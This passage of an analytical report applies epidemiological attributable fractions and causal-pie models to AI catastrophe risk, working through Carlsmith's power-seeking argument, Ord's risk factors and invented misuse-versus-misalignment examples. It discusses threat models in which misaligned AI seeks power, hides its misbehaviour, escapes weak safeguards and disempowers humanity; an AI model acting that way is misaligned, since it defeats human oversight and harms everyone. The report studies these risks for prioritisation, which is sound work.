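The sum falls below 100% whenever more cases needed neither exposure than needed both.

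The rows also differ for reasons unrelated to how the exposures combine. In one case-control study in the 2015 analysis, people who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day were counted as non-smokers. Including them raises the comparison group's risk, so the analysis underestimates every relative risk and overestimates the share of cases that needed neither exposure. Dose probably matters as well. Klebe and colleagues regard asbestosis mainly as a marker of heavy exposure, and in the follow-up by Markowitz and colleagues, the share of cases that needed both exposures was about five times as large among men who had asbestosis.

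Markowitz and colleagues also found that insulators' lung-cancer death rate halved within ten years of quitting smoking and, after thirty years, was close to that of men who had never smoked. The 90% figure for smoking in the first table comes from comparing smokers with men who never started, so a programme that helped insulators to quit would have averted a smaller share of deaths in any ten-year period.

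*Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* (Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2017) covers much lower doses. It pools 14 case-control studies from Europe and Canada, with 16,901 people who had lung cancer and 20,965 who did not. Half of the exposed men in the comparison group had accumulated less than 1.21 fibre-years (one fibre-year is a year of work in air with one fibre per millilitre). An insulation worker in the earlier cohort would have passed that level within one to four months. After adjustment for smoking and other hazardous jobs, the odds ratio for men who had ever worked with asbestos was 1.24, which gives an attributable fraction for asbestos of about 19% among exposed men.

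According to Klebe and colleagues, the data for men in the 2017 analysis fitted a multiplicative pattern, in which asbestos multiplies the risk by the same factor whether or not a man smokes. The effect was more than additive in women, but asbestos raised women's risk little if at all (odds ratio 1.12, confidence interval 0.95 to 1.31).

When risks multiply, the share of cases that needed both exposures equals the product of the two attributable fractions. The Hammond data come close to this pattern, since 80% of 90% is 72%, which matches the 432 deaths out of 602 that needed both. Suppose that smoking multiplied the risk of the men in the 2017 analysis by ten, which gives smoking an attributable fraction of 90%. Then about 17% of the cancers among men with both exposures would have needed both, and the fractions for asbestos and smoking would sum to about 109%. Roughly nine in ten of the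 cancers attributable to asbestos would also be attributable to smoking, at both the low dose and the high dose.

### What the rates leave open

Splitting the 602 deaths into four groups required an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the rates. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) makes the same kind of split with invented numbers. Of 1,000 people with both exposures, 35 develop lung cancer within ten years. The number would be 10 with smoking alone, 5 with asbestos alone and 1 with neither. So 21 of the 35 cases needed both exposures, assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone and that nobody would fall ill from smoking alone and also from asbestos alone. (The paper gives the fraction attributable to asbestos as 61% and the sum of the two fractions as 147%, but 25/35 is 71% and the sum is 157%. The journal version, Pearce (2022), has the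 same error.)

To show why this matters, Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill after either exposure and one who falls ill only after both. They then describe another pair with the same disease rates, in which each person is susceptible to a different exposure.

| | Neither | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: either exposure is enough | well | ill | ill | ill |
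| Group A: both exposures are needed | well | well | well | ill |
| Group B: asbestos is enough | well | ill | well | ill |
| Group B: smoking is enough | well | well | ill | ill |
| Share ill in each group | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If everyone has both exposures, asbestos and smoking each have an attributable fraction of 50% in both groups, and the two fractions add up to 100%. In Group B, each person counts once toward that sum. In Group A, the person who needs both exposures counts twice, and the person for whom either is enough does not count. A researcher who saw only the rates could not tell the groups apart.

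Each of the four people in the table has a different response type, which is a pattern of being ill or well under the four combinations of exposure. According to Pearce and Greenland, Greenland and Poole listed all 16 possible types (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) in 1988, including those in which an exposure protects against illness. Greenland and Poole showed that nine kinds of sufficient cause can produce all 16, because a sufficient cause may require each exposure to be present, require it to be absent, or not involve it.

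Four death rates cannot reveal how many people belong to each of sixteen types. If the exposures never protect anyone, only six types remain: the four in the table, people who fall ill whatever happens, and people who never do. The rates then leave one number open, which is how many of the insulators would have died from either exposure alone. Call that number k. Treating the rates as risks per 100,000 men, the split becomes

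asbestos but not smoking = 47 − k

smoking but not asbestos = 112 − k

either exposure enough = k

both needed = 432 + k

Since none of these can be negative, k is at most 47, and between 432 and 479 of the 602 deaths needed both exposures. The attributable fraction is 80% for asbestos and 90% for smoking whatever the value of k. The number of deaths that removing either exposure would avert is therefore known, even though the exact number caused by each pie is not.

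Even if an exposure protects some people, the conclusion for the insulators barely changes. At most 58 of the 602 would have died with asbestos alone, and at most 123 with smoking alone. That leaves at least 421 who would have died with both exposures but not with either one alone. The same subtraction for the 2015 cohort studies gives 8.90 − 2.72 − 6.42 = −0.24, so the double counting of 8.5% in those data depends on the assumption that neither exposure protects anyone. It is also small enough to be due to chance.

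Rates also don't show how the exposures combine in the body. Pearce and Greenland note that smoking might act early in the development of a cancer and asbestos late, so a man who smoked only at 18 to 20 could develop a cancer that also required asbestos work at 45 to 65. For laboratory evidence on the mechanism, Klebe and colleagues cite findings that asbestos fibres increase the uptake of some of the carcinogens in smoke by lung cells, and that smoke makes the fibres bind to those cells and makes it harder for the airways to clear them. These findings make it plausible that some deaths came from a causal pie containing both exposures, but they don't show how many.

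## Drawing causal pies for AI takeover and AI misuse

The fractions for the insulation workers came from counting deaths, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so the calculation needs a different population. We can use 1,000 imagined futures, with each event happening in as many of them as one person's probabilities imply. If she thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 20%, then 200 of the futures end in one, and those are her cases. For her, the attributable fraction of misalignment is the share of those 200 in which the catastrophe would not have happened if the AI systems had not been misaligned.

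The formulas work as before, but the result now reflects one person's beliefs. Two people may do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about the attributable fraction for misalignment because they started from different probabilities. Epidemiologists who disagree about asbestos can follow more workers, but researchers have no cohort they could follow to settle a disagreement about misalignment.

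A person's beliefs can also contain the kind of confounding that biases Levin's formula. Suppose she thinks catastrophe is much rarer in futures with strong safeguards, partly because governments cooperate in those futures, and cooperating governments also restrain reckless developers. If she compares futures with strong and weak safeguards, she will credit the safeguards with some of the effect of cooperation. To get the fraction right, she has to imagine strengthening the safeguards in the futures where they are weak, changing nothing else, and estimate how many catastrophes would remain.

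### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses a closely related calculation in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophes, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A war between great powers might not be such a catastrophe in itself, but it could make several others more likely, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and disasters involving AI. Ord calls something of this kind a risk factor. Its contribution is the amount by which total risk would fall if the factor were at its minimum:

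contribution = total risk now − total risk with the factor at its minimum

Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guesses that a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the specific dangers he examines. Dividing that contribution by the total risk gives 10%, which is the attributable fraction if the factor can be reduced to zero. Some factors can't be. If researchers could make misalignment rare but never rule it out, its contribution in Ord's sense, divided by the total risk, would be smaller than its attributable fraction.

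Like attributable fractions, contributions overlap, so their sum across all factors could be far more than one in six. If a war pushes a government into deploying a misaligned system that then destroys humanity, the catastrophe counts toward the contributions of both war and misalignment.

Ord's question is also open to confounding. He asks readers how much of their estimate would vanish if they knew that the great powers would stay at peace. But a peaceful century would be evidence that governments had learned to cooperate on AI and dangerous pathogens, so a reader could reasonably lower her estimate by more than preventing war alone would reduce the risk.

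### Carlsmith's argument as a single pie

The best-known attempt to break the risk of AI takeover into steps has the form of one causal pie. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

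| Premise | Probability | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 100% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 100% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 100% |
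| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 100% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

The probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. Because the six premises are slices of a single pie, each has an attributable fraction of 100% for this scenario, and the fractions sum to 600%.

In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but the fractions now sum to 300%. *Summary* (rileyharris, 2023) also retells the argument in three steps but divides it differently, combining the incentives to build the systems with the feasibility of building them. Carlsmith worries that a long list of premises can bias the product downwards, since people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability.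 A longer list also raises the sum of the fractions.

The fractions also don't depend on the size of the total risk. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Each premise has a fraction of 100% under all of these estimates, and would also have one for someone who accepts the argument's structure but thinks the risk is tiny.

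### Which premises are causes

A fraction of 100% is informative only if the premise could have been false while the rest of the world stayed the same. The first three premises meet this condition. They describe what developers can build, what they gain by building it and how hard it is to make the result safe. A ban, a change in the market or a breakthrough in alignment research could each change one of them.

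The sixth premise is a judgement about disempowerment, not a further event. Carlsmith gives it 95% rather than 100% because disempowerment might turn out well, for example if the systems that took over created a good future. Removing this premise would leave humanity just as disempowered and change only the judgement of how bad that was. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps both the fifth and sixth premises to its category "existential consequences", with separate entries for disempowerment and existential catastrophe. Treating these premises as slices of the causal pie would be like listing "the child's brain is damaged" and "brain damage is bad" as causes of phenylketonuria, alongside the genes and the diet.

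The fifth premise does, however, conceal some causes. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Carlsmith thinks the world might pull itself together after a disaster of that size. If it fails to, there will be reasons, such as competition between states, systems that hide their misbehaviour or the cost of switching off something useful. These reasons belong in the pie. The fourth premise is similar. It describes an event on the way to the catastrophe, and Carlsmith expects early warnings before power-seeking does damage on that scale, so the event also requires people to respond badly to the warnings. Replacing the last three premises with the failures behind them gives a pie of this kind:

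takeover = capable systems and incentives to deploy them and alignment is hard and people fail to correct the problem and U

Carlsmith also says that his estimate is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Developers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or they might deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. Each of these scenarios is a different causal pie, and a premise missing from any of them has an attributable fraction below 100% for power-seeking catastrophes as a whole.

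His figures give a rough idea of how large the difference might be. In the six-premise version, the third premise has a probability of 40% given strong incentives. The shorter version does not assume strong incentives, and there he lowers the figure to 35%, because without them fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy. Since he thinks strong incentives are 80% likely,

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15

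so the figure without strong incentives must be 15%. If everything after that step is equally likely either way, removing the incentives would lower the risk in the ratio of 35 to 15, which gives them an attributable fraction of 57%. Carlsmith rounded his numbers and didn't choose them for this purpose, so the 57% should not be taken as his view. It does show that a premise can be indispensable to an argument while removing it in the real world would leave much of the danger in place.

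Carlsmith's estimate covers only misaligned power-seeking. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people and those caused by misaligned systems that do not seek power. Misalignment is therefore necessary in his scenario by definition, and the 100% figure does not measure how important misalignment is compared with misuse, which would require causal pies for both.

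### Pies for takeover, misuse and mixtures of the two

Most classifications of AI risk sort catastrophes by their main cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts them by who or what is primarily responsible, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk (the unintended combined effects of AI on society). It also lists amplifiers, including races between developers, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate, which make all three more likely and more severe.

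The pie model has no counterpart to primary responsibility, because its slices have no size. Grey and Segerie acknowledge the difficulty, writing that most real AI risks will combine several categories and citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category cleanly. They use the categories as an aid to explanation. Problems arise when someone assigns percentages to the categories and reads each percentage as the amount of risk that eliminating that category would remove.

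*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes closer to drawing pies. It describes four pathways to catastrophe and lists the factors each depends on.

| Pathway | Factors it shares with the other three | Factors of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | Capability, external access, weak safeguards | Misalignment, autonomy, persistence, strategic competence |
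| Human misuse | Capability, external access, weak safeguards | Harmful human purposes |
| Organisational failure | Capability, external access, weak safeguards | Vulnerable organisations |
| Competitive deployment | Capability, external access, weak safeguards | Pressure to deploy |

External access means the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as software tools, communication links or people who act on its advice. If every row were a complete pie and there were no others, capability, access and weak safeguards would each have an attributable fraction of 100%. These three fractions would add up to 300%, without counting misalignment or misuse.

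Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers and refuse to multiply the factors together, because multiplying them would assume that every factor is necessary. A single action can do lasting damage even if the system stops running right after it, so persistence is a slice of some takeover pies but not others. The rows of their table are therefore best read as families of pies. Capability and weak safeguards probably appear in most of these pies, but that is a judgement about the world and does not follow from the table.

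They also say that the pathways affect one another, since competition can weaken safeguards and failures inside an organisation can give a system more access. Pressure to deploy may then be a cause of another slice. If a company drops its monitoring to beat a rival to market, both the rivalry and the missing monitoring are critical to what follows, just as a landlord's stinginess and the missing handrail may both be critical to a broken hip. Giving each a fraction of 100% is correct, although they describe one failure at different stages.

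Leaving aside the two organisational pathways, the simplest pies for takeover and misuse differ in one slice:

takeover = capable AI and weak safeguards and misalignment and U

misuse = capable AI and weak safeguards and a group that intends mass harm and U

Other catastrophes need both misalignment and a malicious group. Grey and Segerie point out that misuse can enable misalignment by corrupting the way a system is trained. For instance, a group might train a system to attack one country and find that it attacks everyone. The group's intent and the system's misalignment would both be critical, so listing the catastrophe under only "misuse" or only "misalignment" would make the other look less important than it is.

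Some catastrophes require neither misalignment nor misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people handing over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take the decisions back. This can happen without any obvious malfunction and without anyone intending harm. Grey and Segerie would count much of this as systemic risk. Anyone who divides all AI risk between misalignment and misuse has to force such cases into one of the two or leave them out.

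It isn't always clear which of these outcomes an estimate covers. Ord thinks the most plausible existential risk from AI is a system seizing control, but he also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes these passages, and its author is unsure how many of the scenarios Ord means to include. If the slow slide does not require misaligned systems, adding it to the outcome would lower the fraction attributable to misalignment, even if nobody had changed their mind about takeover.

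### Definitions that already contain a cause

AI companies have written similar distinctions into their safety policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since replaced, Anthropic named two main sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and autonomy. It defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. The second condition makes the model a critical component of every catastrophe the policy covers, so capable AI has an attributable fraction of 100% by definition.

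However, weak safeguards would also pass the test in every catastrophe that strong ones would have averted, as would a malicious user. Only the word "directly" distinguishes the AI model from these other causes, and the causal-pie model has no equivalent of it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that a focus on direct causes overlooks contributing ones. One of her examples is an arms race over advanced AI that leads to a conflict between states, which might not have happened without the AI even if the AI never fired a weapon.

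Kasirzadeh also criticises the policy for assessing one model at a time. Adversaries might combine several models, each of which evaluators had judged safe, to cause a harm that none could cause alone. The models would then be separate slices of one pie, and withdrawing any one of them would prevent the harm. An evaluator who tests each model separately would find that none is sufficient for the harm, which is true of every component cause, and could wrongly conclude that none is dangerous.

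Another approach is to put every catastrophe under exactly one heading from the start. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe if developers build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2070. The total is about 12%, with about 6% from losing control of AGI and about 6% from everything else, including older dangers that AI makes worse. These figures add up because the categories are meant to be exhaustive. They resemble Lee and Wu's causal-pie weights, which sort deaths into groups, and they do not show how much risk would remain if every system were aligned. Some catastrophes under "everything else" might also have needed a misaligned system, and some cases of lost control might have needed a malicious group.

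### A four-component example

A small model with invented numbers makes the overlap visible. Nothing in it is an estimate of real risk. It has four component causes:

| Letter | Component | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | Developers build highly capable AI | 0.8 |
| M | The AI is misaligned | 0.3 |
| H | A group with access to the AI intends mass harm | 0.2 |
| W | The safeguards around the AI are weak | 0.5 |

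The four are independent, so the probability that any set of them occurs together is the product of their probabilities. (M is the chance that the AI is misaligned if developers build it.) There are three pies:

catastrophe = (C and W and M) or (C and W and H) or (C and M and H)

The first pie is a takeover, in which a misaligned system gets past weak safeguards without help from anyone who wants a catastrophe. The second is misuse, in which a malicious group uses a system that does exactly what it is told. The third leaves out weak safeguards (W), because its safeguards would have stopped either a misaligned system or a malicious group alone but fail when the two work together. For example, people inside the company that runs a misaligned system might deliberately give it the permissions that the safeguards were meant to deny. Capable AI (C) is a necessary cause because it appears in all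 three pies. Once developers have built it, any two of misalignment, malicious people and weak safeguards are enough.

Of 1,000 possible futures, 200 end in catastrophe, and these fall into four groups. The count in the first row, for example, is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, where the final 0.8 is the chance that no malicious group has access.

| Components present | Futures | Averted without C | Averted without W | Averted without M | Averted without H |
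|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, W and M | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| C, W and H | 56 | 56 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| C, M and H | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| All four | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 152 | 120 | 80 |
| Attributable fraction | | 100% | 76% | 60% | 40% |

The total risk is 20%, and the fractions sum to 276%. When no component is protective, this sum always equals the average number of critical components per case. The first three rows contain 176 futures with three critical components each. In the 24 futures of the last row, all three pies are complete, so removing W, M or H would leave one pie intact and only C is critical. The average is therefore (176 × 3 + 24 × 1) / 200 = 2.76 critical components per catastrophe.

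If each factor's minimum is zero, Ord's measure gives a contribution of 20 percentage points for C, 15.2 for W, 12 for M and 8 for H. These add up to 55.2 points, although there are only 20 points of risk to remove. If the best achievable research could reduce the chance of misalignment only from 0.3 to 0.1, the total risk would fall from 20% to 12%, so misalignment's contribution would be 8 points instead of 12.

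### Why misalignment and misuse seem to add up

The fractions for M and H are 60% and 40%, which sum to 100%. Every pie contains at least one of the two, so removing both would prevent every catastrophe. Someone who knew only these facts would naturally conclude that 60% of the catastrophes are due to misalignment and 40% to misuse.

In the table, only misalignment is critical in 48% of the catastrophes, only malicious intent in 28%, both in 12%, and neither in 12%. The attributable fractions are therefore 60% for misalignment and 40% for malicious intent. They sum to 100% because the group counted twice happens to be as large as the group not counted at all.

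The two groups are the same size only because weak safeguards (W) were given a probability of one half. Both groups contain C, M and H, but the first has strong safeguards and the second has weak ones. The next table changes the probability of W and keeps the other three fixed.

| Probability of weak safeguards | Total risk | Fraction for M | Fraction for H | Sum | Both critical | Neither critical |
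|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 79.6% | 69.4% | 149.0% | 55.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.9 | 32.2% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 88.1% | 1.5% | 13.4% |

If safeguards are usually strong, most catastrophes require both a misaligned system (M) and a malicious group (H), so the fractions overlap heavily. If safeguards are usually weak, either one is enough, and when both are present, removing only one would not prevent the catastrophe. The fractions for M and H change by 20 to 40 percentage points across the table, even though nothing about misalignment or malicious groups has changed.

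People who agree about the total risk can still disagree about the attributable fractions. Suppose a second person agrees about C and W but thinks that misalignment has a probability of 0.1 and a malicious group with access a probability of 0.4. Her total risk is also 20%, but her attributable fractions are 20% for misalignment and 80% for malicious intent. Asking both people only for the probability of an AI catastrophe would not reveal this disagreement.

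These figures all depend on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful if malicious groups can cause misalignment by corrupting training. Suppose the original numbers hold, except that the AI is misaligned with probability 0.6 where such a group has access and 0.225 where none does. Misalignment still has an overall probability of 0.3, and the total risk is still 20%. Removing the malicious groups would now also remove the misalignment they cause, so the risk would fall to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.225, or 9%. The fraction for malicious intent rises from 40% to 55%, while the fraction for misalignment remains 60%. The two now sum to 115%, even though weak safeguards still have a probability of one half.

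## What it means to say misalignment "accounts for" a share of the risk

In the four-component example, removing misalignment would avert 120 of the 200 catastrophes, so its attributable fraction is 60%. But someone who says misalignment "accounts for 60% of the risk" may instead mean that misaligned systems would help produce 60% of the catastrophes, that 60% of the catastrophes should be classified as "misalignment", or that misalignment deserves 60% of the blame.

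Epidemiologists have had a similar problem. Greenland and Robins collected textbook definitions of the attributable fraction and found them ambiguous. Some seemed to cover only the cases that would not have happened without the exposure, and others covered every case in which the exposure played a part.

### Cases created and cases brought forward

Greenland and Robins imagine a cohort of former soldiers who were near a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, none in the first five years and six in the last five. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the excess is six cases.

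At least two explanations of what the radiation did fit these numbers. It may have caused mutations that gave six men leukaemia and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have made every man who was going to develop leukaemia do so five years early. In that case, the six men who fell ill in the last five years would otherwise have fallen ill after the 20 years were up, and the other 18 would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, but later.

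| | Mutations in six men | Every man aged by five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the radiation did not affect | 18 | 0 |
| Cases it brought forward within the 20 years | 0 | 18 |
| Cases that would not have occurred within the 20 years | 6 | 6 |
| Excess fraction | 25% | 25% |
| Etiologic fraction | 25% | 100% |

Greenland and Robins call the six men in the third row excess cases. Etiologic cases are all those in which the radiation played a part, so they include the excess cases and the cases it brought forward:

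excess fraction = excess cases / all cases

etiologic fraction = (excess cases + cases brought forward) / all cases

The excess fraction can never be larger than the fraction of cases in which the radiation played a part, because if a man who fell ill would have stayed well for the whole 20 years without the radiation, it must have contributed to his illness.

A comparison group of unexposed soldiers would show that 18 cases were going to happen anyway, but not how many of those 18 the radiation brought on early. A larger cohort would not solve this problem. If the radiation protected nobody, the data give the excess fraction but only a lower bound on the etiologic fraction. If it also protected some men, the surplus over the comparison group is smaller than the number of excess cases, and the bound is weaker.

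This matters in court. Greenland and Robins discuss legislation that would compensate people in full only if there was more than a 50% chance that the exposure caused their disease. None of the 24 soldiers would be paid if the etiologic fraction were 25%, and all of them would be if it were 100%. Schachtman Law, a legal blog, calls Greenland's objections of this kind speculative and replies that researchers can study the relevant subgroup when there is serious evidence that an exposure affects people unevenly. That would help if, for instance, only men with a certain gene were susceptible, but researchers still couldn't tell which of the expected cases within that subgroup had come early.

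In *Unraveling Causality*, the epidemiologist Etsuji Suzuki distinguishes the accelerating etiologic proportion, which is the share of cases that the exposure brought forward, from the total etiologic proportion, which is the share that it caused. The two can differ because an exposure can cause an outcome while blocking something that would have caused it sooner. Suppose a drug cures an infection that would have killed a patient within a week, but damages his liver so badly that he dies a year later. The drug caused his death but also delayed it, so his case counts only toward the total proportion.

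Similarly, a government might seize a reckless developer's AI systems just before a misaligned one escaped, then use them five years later to make its own rule permanent. Misuse would have caused that catastrophe, but it would also have delayed catastrophe by five years. This report's etiologic fraction includes such cases. In the four-component example, no component ever prevents a pie from being completed, so Suzuki's two proportions are the same unless two pies are completed at the same moment.

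### A catastrophe in 2032 that pre-empts one in 2038

Vineis and Kriebel (2006), in *Causal models in epidemiology*, object that Rothman's pies "do not tackle the temporal sequence at all". For AI catastrophes, the order in which causes occur can determine whether removing one does any lasting good.

Suppose a malicious group uses AI to cause a catastrophe in 2032. Had the group failed, a misaligned system would have caused one in 2038. This is pre-emption, in which one sufficient cause produces the outcome before another would have. Misuse could plausibly come first. The LessWrong post *loss of alignment is not the high order bit for ai risk* argues that AI will be able to do serious harm in the wrong hands well before it can through misalignment.

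Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme who is killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, whether he would otherwise have lived for ten more seconds or seventy more years. In the same way, misuse caused the catastrophe of 2032. Whether removing misuse would have *prevented* a catastrophe depends on the closing date. Without misuse, there would have been no catastrophe by the end of 2035, but there would have been one by 2100, because the misaligned system would have struck in 2038. Removing misalignment alone would not have prevented a catastrophe by either date, because misuse would still have caused the one in 2032.

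A larger set of futures shows how this changes the fractions. Suppose that 100 of the futures someone imagines contain a catastrophe by 2100:

- In 40, misuse causes it in 2032, and misalignment would have caused one in 2038.
- In 20, misuse causes it in 2032, and nothing else would have caused one.
- In 40, misalignment causes it in 2038, and there is no misuse.

| Closing date | Catastrophes | Produced by misuse | Averted without misuse | Etiologic fraction of misuse | Excess fraction of misuse |
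|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2035 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| End of 2100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 20% |

The etiologic fraction falls only because the later closing date adds 40 catastrophes to the total, while misuse still produces the same 60. The excess fraction falls much further, because in 40 of those 60 futures removing misuse would only have delayed the catastrophe. Gatto and Campbell would call these 40 futures redundant etiologic cases. Misalignment has an excess fraction of 40% by 2100, so the two excess fractions sum to only 60%, and the 40 redundant cases count toward neither.

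Six more years could still be very valuable. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time lost directly when timing matters, because the etiologic fraction doesn't measure it. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood and Huntington's disease usually in adulthood, yet both have etiologic fractions for death close to 100% among the people who have them. In the table, removing misuse would avert 20 catastrophes and delay 40 others by six years. If people might use those six years to solve the alignment problem, the catastrophe of 2038 was not certain, and removing misuse would avert more than 20.

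#### When the closing date matters

The closing date can also matter when nothing as neat as two dated catastrophes is involved. Suppose that a race between AI developers doubles a constant yearly risk r. The chance of a catastrophe within t years is 1 − e^(−2rt) with the race and 1 − e^(−rt) without it, so

excess fraction of the race = (e^(−rt) − e^(−2rt)) / (1 − e^(−2rt)) = 1 / (1 + e^(rt))

If r is 2% a year, the race's excess fraction is about 48% over five years, 27% over fifty and 12% over a century. The race could therefore account for half of the risk in any given year but 12% of the risk over the century. Greenland and Robins use the same mathematics for an exposure that halves everyone's lifetime. Its etiologic fraction is 100%, because it hastens every death. It accounts for 50% of the death rate, and its excess fraction is 27% over a period equal to the average unexposed lifetime.

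In ordinary medicine the date often matters less. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the excess fraction as a function of age, but in its examples, from a large British health study, the fraction usually changes little with age. This is probably because most of these diseases affect a minority of people, so few people who get one would soon have got it from another cause anyway.

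Suppose someone thinks misalignment has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if nothing else does so first, and that this chance is independent of misuse. She should expect removing misuse to avert 95% of the misuse catastrophes for good. Someone who puts the chance at 90% should expect this to avert only 10% of them and delay the rest. The two could agree on how likely misuse is to cause a catastrophe in 2032 and still disagree about how much preventing misuse would achieve.

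Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024), in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, point out that epidemiologists developed attributable fractions before they adopted counterfactual thinking. They suggest this may be why published fractions do not always make clear which scenarios they compare. Claims about AI that give a percentage but no end date also leave unclear which scenarios they compare.

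### Four readings of "accounts for"

In the four-component example, a catastrophe requires highly capable AI and any two of misalignment, a malicious group and weak safeguards. This example illustrates the possible meanings of "accounts for". "Mixed cases" are the 48 catastrophes (24% of the total) in which the AI is misaligned *and* a malicious group has access to it.

| What "accounts for" means | Misalignment | Malicious group | What it helps to decide |
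|---|---|---|---|
| Share that would not happen without it (excess fraction) | 60% | 40% | Which problem to work on |
| Share it helps to produce (etiologic fraction) | 60–72% | 40–52% | What to watch for and investigate |
| Share of scenarios filed under its name | 48–72% | 28–52% | How to divide up the work |
| Share of the blame | No value without a rule | No value without a rule | Who should pay or be punished |

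A funder who wants to know how much a complete solution to misalignment would reduce the risk needs the excess fraction. Funders also need to know how far their money can reduce misalignment and at what cost, which the fraction does not measure.

**The etiologic fraction.** In the 120 futures where misalignment is critical, every complete pie contains it, so it helped to produce the catastrophe. In another 24 futures all four components are present, and whether misalignment helped depends on the order in which they appear. Once developers have built the AI, the first two of the other three components to appear complete a pie, so misalignment is left out only if it comes last. If it always comes last in these futures, its etiologic fraction is 60%, and if it never does, the fraction is 72%. If each of the three is equally likely to come last, misalignment helps to produce 16 of the 24 catastrophes,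 and the fraction is 68%.

People who design warning systems should care about the etiologic fraction, because they want to know which chain of events is likely to happen first. The fraction can also matter for moral reasons. Greenland and Robins think that a large etiologic fraction for homelessness as a cause of death would be a social concern even if housing gave some people only a little more time. For example, someone saved from freezing by a dormitory might soon die of the effects of alcoholism.

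Many people who divide up AI risk assign each scenario to a single category. Takeovers without a malicious group make up 48% of the catastrophes, misuse of aligned systems makes up 28%, and mixed cases make up the remaining 24%. Misalignment's share is 48% if we count all the mixed cases as misuse and 72% if we count them all as misalignment. The misalignment and misuse shares add up to 100% however we assign the mixed cases, which makes it easy to mistake them for a complete account of what causes the risk.

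Labels help people decide who should work on what. *Risk Areas*, a web page presenting a report on the safety of artificial general intelligence, groups risks by the kind of measures that could address them. In misuse, the adversary is a user who tells the AI to cause harm, while in misalignment it is the AI itself, which does something it knows its developer did not intend. (This is narrower than the definition used here, which does not require the AI to know.) Mixed cases have both adversaries. Either the misuse team or the misalignment team might be able to stop them, but nobody will if each team leaves them to the other.

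How much the filing rule matters depends on the safeguards. If weak safeguards have a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, mixed cases make up 61% of the catastrophes, and the share labeled misalignment can be anywhere from 24% to 86%. Misalignment's excess fraction is 80%. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. The numbers here support a weaker conclusion. The distinction is still useful for the 76% of cases in the original example that are not mixed, but a percentage based on it means little unless we know how the mixed cases were filed.

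**Blame.** Greenland and Robins propose a way to divide compensation between two parties, such as an asbestos company and a tobacco company. Each pays in full for the cases attributable only to its own product, and they split the cases attributable to both. If we treat all the mixed cases as joint, the share for misalignment is

48% + P × 24%

where P is the proportion of the joint cases charged to the party responsible for misalignment. With P at 0, 1/2 and 1, the share is 48%, 60% and 72%. Greenland and Robins call choosing P "a legal rather than a scientific problem".

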